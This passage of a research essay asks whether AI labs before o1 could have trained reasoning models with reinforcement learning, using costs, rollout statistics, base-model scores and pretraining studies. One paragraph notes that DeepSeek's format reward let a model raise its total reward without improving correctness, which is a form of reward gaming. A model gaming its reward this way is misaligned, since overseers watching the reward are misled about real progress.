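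High costs per answer also tend not to last. Ord's comparison of o1 and o3 suggests that ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens, so a developer with many users can spend more on training to make each answer cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. A lab in 2022 also couldn't have known that costs would fall this way.

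Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost of an answer should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. An answer costing $2.70 is expensive for small talk but cheap if it replaces an hour of an expert's time. High costs per answer would therefore have been a good reason to limit a reasoning model's release to a few paying customers, but a weak reason not to build one.

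### What a demonstration would have needed

A lab before o1 could also have kept its search small, because it needed only a crude recipe that produced one clear improvement. Khatri and colleagues already had a recipe that worked and were looking for the best one available. By the earlier estimates, a short trial would have cost less than $1,000 on the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and around $15,000 on the largest GPT-3. A hundred trials on the largest model would have cost about $1.5 million, or 0.4% of OpenAI's 2022 budget for computing and data.

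The weakness of this argument is that a cheap trial on a small model can fail even when the method works on a larger one, as DeepSeek's first attempts did. DeepSeek now recommends testing this kind of RL on "sufficiently large and expressive models". Even a hundred trials on the full GPT-3 would have been wasted if the model was too weak to learn from them.

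## Whether the base models of 2020 to 2023 could have learned to reason

A lab with GPT-3's budget could have afforded some RL, but only on the base model it had at the time. The most direct test of whether this would have worked would be to apply R1-Zero's recipe to a public model from those years, such as Llama 2. The main studies of how the base model affects RL use newer models, so they are only indirect evidence about the older ones. The older models' test scores are also useful, because they show how often the models would have produced a right answer for RL to reward.

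### How often a group of rollouts is useful

A group of 16 answers, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, is useful only if it is mixed, with some answers right and some wrong. If each answer has a chance p of being right:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed groups | Answers needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 110 |
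| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 15.6% (DeepSeek-V3 on AIME) | 93% | 17 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 99% | 15% | 110 |

The method works best on problems of medium difficulty, and very easy problems waste as much computing as very hard ones. Larger groups don't help much at the lowest success rates. With 64 answers per question, 6% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 0.1%, but each group takes four times as much computing as a group of 16, so the lab still has to generate about 1,000 answers per mixed group.

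Those rare successes may also be useless for training. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time. A model that does no better than that would mostly be rewarded for luck.

DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this reward had the same weight as the one for correctness. The model could therefore learn the format even from a group of answers that were all wrong, and a lab that watched only the total reward might have thought a weak model was learning to reason.

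The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, which is never true. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test. If it has a 5% chance of solving each problem, 56% of its groups are mixed. If it always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others, no groups are mixed. An average score therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of mixed groups.

### What the older models could solve

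In 2021, the best language models were very bad at competition maths. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, sorted into five levels of difficulty. GPT-3 solved 5.2% of the test problems, while a computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like maths solved about 40% of a small sample.

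The table adds later models and GSM8K, a set of much easier word problems. The PaLM and Minerva scores come from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), and the Llama 2 scores come from Touvron and colleagues. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text.

| Model | MATH | Mixed groups on MATH, at most | GSM8K |
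|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | 5.2% | 57% | – |
| PaLM, 540 billion (2022) | 8.8% | 77% | 56.5% |
| Minerva, 540 billion (2022) | 33.6% | almost 100% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion (2023) | 2.5% | 33% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion (2023) | 13.5% | 90% | 56.8% |

PaLM and the largest Llama 2 solved more than half of the GSM8K problems, so RL on school word problems would have had many correct answers to reward. The easier MATH problems would also have provided a usable signal. The signal was probably very weak on the hardest of MATH's five levels, which includes AIME problems.

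GPT-3 is a much more doubtful case. Its score of 5.2% could in theory produce mixed groups more than half the time, but a version of GPT-2 with only 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after some training on maths exercises. Much of a score this low may come from lucky guesses at common answers. None of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored above 15%, even on the easiest problems.

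"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered straight away. This would have been a serious problem for RL, because if rollouts with written reasoning are right less often, training makes them less likely and the model learns to skip the reasoning. A lab that tried RL on such a model in 2021 could have ended up with shorter answers and concluded that the method didn't work. By 2022 this had changed for the largest models, and PaLM's GSM8K score depends on a prompt that includes worked solutions.

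Success rates during RL would have been somewhat lower than these scores suggest. When Lewkowycz and colleagues had the model answer each problem once, it always picked the most likely token, but RL needs some randomness to get 16 different answers to the same problem.

Still, repeated sampling found many more right answers. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 27.6% of MATH problems when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 256, at least one was right for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. After checking a sample by hand, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure without them was still above 68%. So the model could already write a sound solution to at least two thirds of the problems, but not reliably.

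Results in programming were similar. HumanEval is a set of short coding tasks that a computer can check by running the program. The largest Llama 2 model solved 29.9% of them at the first attempt and 89.0% within 100 attempts. The largest first-generation Llama model, from early 2023, solved 23.7% at the first attempt and 79.3% within 100. Both models produced correct answers that RL could have reinforced, without any special training.

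### DeepSeek's mixed results with small models

A signal is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to reason at length. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that these models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and couldn't use the extra length to solve more problems.

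However, the same supplement describes a 7-billion-parameter model that did learn. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, for about 10,000 updates. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025 it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version.

So there is no fixed minimum size. Qwen2-Math, a specialist maths model, most likely succeeded because it was trained on much more mathematical text, though DeepSeek doesn't say which 7-billion-parameter model failed or how long it was trained.

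DeepSeek picked this model because it came out a month before o1, so it couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning. It could still have learned from ordinary solutions by ChatGPT and similar systems, which had been spreading on the web for almost two years.

### Longer pretraining makes RL work better

The effects of size, data and training length are hard to separate in commercial models, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what data they were trained on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by using chess. Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, with four tokens for each move. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and applied RL to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

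The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The results fit this rule:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts games it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The function f gives the score at the reference amount of RL compute, and g gives the slope, which is the number of points the model gains each time RL compute rises tenfold. Shen and colleagues fitted both functions to their runs.

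Longer pretraining helped in both ways. Models with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at the lowest reference level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest. The slope was also steeper for models that had seen more tokens, and the number of parameters affected it less.

GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. If the chess result carries over to language, a model with so little training data for its size starts RL from a lower level and gains less from each extra dollar. Little of GPT-3's training text was about maths. If the share was 1%, an illustrative figure, it trained on 3 billion tokens of maths, compared with 38.5 billion in the dataset Google built for Minerva.

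Shen and colleagues also studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL was 5% at small compute budgets and rose to 32% as the budget grew. When a model has had little pretraining, extra compute helps more if it goes to pretraining. Labs in 2020 therefore had a good reason to put pretraining first, whether or not they thought of it that way. By 2023 they had scaled up pretraining enormously but still used almost no compute on RL for reasoning.

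To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions along the way, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained it with RL on about 25,000 maths problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.

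By the usual counting rule, the longest of these pretraining runs took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.4% of GPT-3's. So RL can improve even a model pretrained with very little compute if most of its training text is about the subject. But the experiments covered only one model size, and both the web pages and the worked solutions are newer than GPT-3. Shen and colleagues call the result early evidence.

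### Habits that RL can build on

Two models can start with the same score and still respond very differently to RL. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the arithmetic game from the TinyZero experiment. The models are about the same size, both came out in September 2024, and both started out bad at the game. After the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

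Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate after about 30 steps of RL. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen sometimes checked its results or gave up on an approach and tried another even before RL. Llama rarely did either. RL can only strengthen behavior that already appears in successful answers, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never goes back to fix a mistake. A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these habits than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

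The researchers tested whether the habits caused the difference by fine-tuning Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions full of checking and backtracking. After the same RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with the wrong final answer worked as well, provided they showed the same habits. Filling the answers with meaningless placeholder tokens did not help, so the extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

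They got a similar result with more general text. They selected pages that contained these habits from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material. After RL on Countdown, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on text about similar subjects but with hardly any checking or backtracking, improved little.

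This is the best evidence that the text was the bottleneck. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 8.3 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a trivial amount even in 2020, and it allowed the model to keep improving instead of getting stuck. The habits were uncommon even in collections of mathematical web pages. People usually publish a finished solution and leave out the failed attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the Countdown solutions, so a lab in 2021 would have needed another source of such text. It could have paid people to write it. At three quarters of a word per token, 8.3 million tokens is around 6 million words, a big but feasible commission. The writers wouldn't have needed to be good at maths, if wrong solutions work as well as right ones. But the lab would first have needed to know that such text was what the model lacked. The experiment also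 covers only one game and one small model, and Gandhi and colleagues expect that other tasks may need other habits.

They also mention that earlier attempts at RL with checkable answers, which they date to between 2022 and 2024, stopped improving after a few rounds. Those attempts came closest to trying RL on models of the period. They may have stalled because the base models lacked the right habits or because the methods were worse, and the results don't show which.

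### Whether RL adds anything new

If RL only makes a model more consistent, it would have helped an old model only on problems the model could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that RL mostly just improves consistency. On pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, RL-trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small, such as 1, but lower when k was large. The base models could also already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers introduced new ways of reasoning.

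On this view, a base model's pass@k at a large k is roughly the ceiling for RL, and some of the older models would have had ceilings far above their single-attempt scores. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% with one attempt, and its ceiling would have been at least 68%. For the largest Llama 2, the ceiling on HumanEval would have been around 89%, three times its single-attempt score. Even half of these gains would have been large enough for a lab to notice in 2022 or 2023.

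Pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability because it counts correct answers reached by luck or faulty reasoning. A model that guessed AIME answers at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined Minerva solutions that were the only one of 256 samples to reach the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in about 30% of them. GPT-3's ceiling on MATH could therefore be much lower than its pass@k.

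Later studies found cases where RL does extend what a model can solve. Zhang and colleagues pretrained their 100-million-parameter model on synthetic maths problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. RL didn't improve its pass@128 on problems of that length. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what it had learned, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points, provided the RL problems were in that range. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve, was much less effective.

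They also tested whether RL can carry a skill into an unfamiliar setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. RL failed to do this when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining examples, and worked well from about 1%. This suggests that an old model would have needed some worked reasoning in its pretraining text, but not a great deal. The percentages come from a very small model and artificial problems, so they shouldn't be applied directly to web text.

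Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in larger models. After RL on maths, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 than before, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the answers by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies would presumably have appeared in a larger sample from the base model.

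The chess experiments help explain why the results differ. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced moves the model was already likely to play. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves that were already likely. Shen and colleagues think this is why pass@1 rises while pass@16 often doesn't.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for the older models, because both sides agree that RL can make a model much more reliable on problems it sometimes solves, and PaLM, Minerva and Llama 2 could each solve many problems on some attempts. The two sides disagree about how much further RL could have taken these models. Getting from Minerva's level to R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME would have required a large improvement on problems that the base model hardly ever solved, and nobody has shown that RL alone can produce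 one.

Sampling many answers and taking the most common one is no substitute for RL. It raised the largest Minerva model's MATH score from 33.6% to 50.3% without further training, which may have made RL look less necessary in 2022, but it helps much less on harder problems. DeepSeek reports that voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because the model starts each attempt from scratch and can't correct mistakes made in the others. Voting also works only when the right answer is common, while a model trained by RL with a checker can learn from a right answer that is rare.

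### The same compute, a better base model

The older base models were weaker than the ones that later learned to reason, but in several cases they took about as much computing to pretrain. Alibaba gives 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 family. If the 3-billion-parameter version saw all of them:

6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is almost exactly the training compute GPT-3 used. By the same calculation, the 7-billion-parameter version used close to as much as Llama 2 70B. DeepSeek-V3 used about 30% more than PaLM.

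| Older model | Pretraining, FLOP | Newer base model | Pretraining, FLOP | The newer model after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2 × 10²³ | about 60% on Countdown |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 81.4% on MATH-500, 17.9% on AIME 2024 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 77.9% on AIME 2024 |

Raw compute was therefore not the obstacle. In 2022 Google had enough to pretrain a model close to DeepSeek-V3, if it had known how. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about six times as much compute on GPT-4 as DeepSeek-V3 took.

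The developers of GPT-3 and Qwen2.5-3B divided their compute very differently between parameters and training tokens. GPT-3 had 58 times as many parameters and was trained on a sixtieth as many tokens. In the chess study, tokens did more than parameters to make RL effective, so the newer choice of fewer parameters and more tokens is better for RL as well as for ordinary use. Generating rollouts also takes much less compute with a small model. For the same number of tokens, RL on Qwen2.5-3B takes less than 2% of the FLOP it would take on GPT-3. V3's mixture-of-experts design brings a similar saving.

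The other big difference is the training text, and Minerva shows how much it mattered. Google made Minerva by training the finished 540-billion-parameter PaLM on another 26 billion tokens, mostly scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. This took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of the compute for PaLM's original pretraining, and raised the MATH score from 8.8% to 33.6%. Even the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1%, well above the full-sized PaLM.

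A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated from existing models and estimated that reaching 40% on MATH through size alone would take about 10³⁵ parameters. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. Minerva, the same kind of model trained on better text, got most of the way to 40%, and passed it with voting.

Minerva is probably the best candidate among the models with published maths scores from 2020 to 2022. It produced plenty of right answers to reward, and PaLM's design made generating many answers at once relatively efficient. Its average score on MATH was not far below the starting scores of some successful RL runs. In the PocketRL experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 50.0% on a subset of MATH when it always picked the most likely token. But the Countdown experiment showed that a similar starting score doesn't guarantee a similar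 gain, and no one has published a measurement of how often Minerva checked its own work.

Answer length would have been a limit too. Lewkowycz and colleagues let Minerva write at most 512 tokens, and R1-Zero often needed thousands. This problem looks solvable. In Meta's tests for Llama 2, doubling a model's maximum text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens didn't make it worse at ordinary tasks. Touvron and colleagues also fine-tuned the first Llama on texts twice as long as those in its pretraining, and it seemed to handle them. Neither test was near R1-Zero's limit, which was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, but a few thousand would probably have been enough to show that longer reasoning helped.

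### Could a lab have built the better model earlier?

The main weakness of the equal-compute comparison is that it implies a lab could have chosen to build the newer models in 2020. Developers found the better designs and data through years of experiments, and the totals in the table leave out the compute those experiments used. They also had stronger models to help. Gandhi and colleagues needed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to find and rewrite the right web pages, and no comparable tool existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Collecting 18 trillion tokens of decent text would have been a huge project in itself.

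Newer web text may also have helped the newer models. V3 may have picked up some of its ability from AI-written answers on the web pages it trained on, which a lab in 2020 could not have collected at any price. If those answers were essential, the delay had little to do with the RL recipe, because labs would have had to wait until chatbots had put enough worked solutions on the web.

There are three reasons to doubt that it was essential. Google built Minerva before ChatGPT existed, and most of the improvement came from keeping formulas intact when cleaning up web pages and from adding scientific papers, neither of which required a stronger model to write anything. The chess models learned from human games played in 2022, and their fine-tuning used lines of play from another model pretrained on the same kind of games, yet RL still improved them a lot. Countdown solutions with wrong answers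 were enough to prepare Llama for RL, so the model that writes the examples doesn't have to be good at the task.

None of this proves that the same approach would have worked for general reasoning in language. Minerva never went through an R1-style RL stage, at least in the Google team's published work, and chess is a narrow game, usually with only a few dozen legal moves per turn.

A fairly cheap experiment on BLOOM would settle most of this today. BLOOM has public weights, is about the size of GPT-3 and came out before ChatGPT. Training it on 26 billion tokens of human-written maths, as Google did with PaLM, would take about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 19,000 H100-hours, or $39,000 at $2 an hour. A short RL trial with 64,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would add about $3,000, even at R1-Zero's poor efficiency. Running the trial with and without the extra maths training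 would help show whether the pretraining text was the main problem, though failure in both cases could also mean that the trial was too short.
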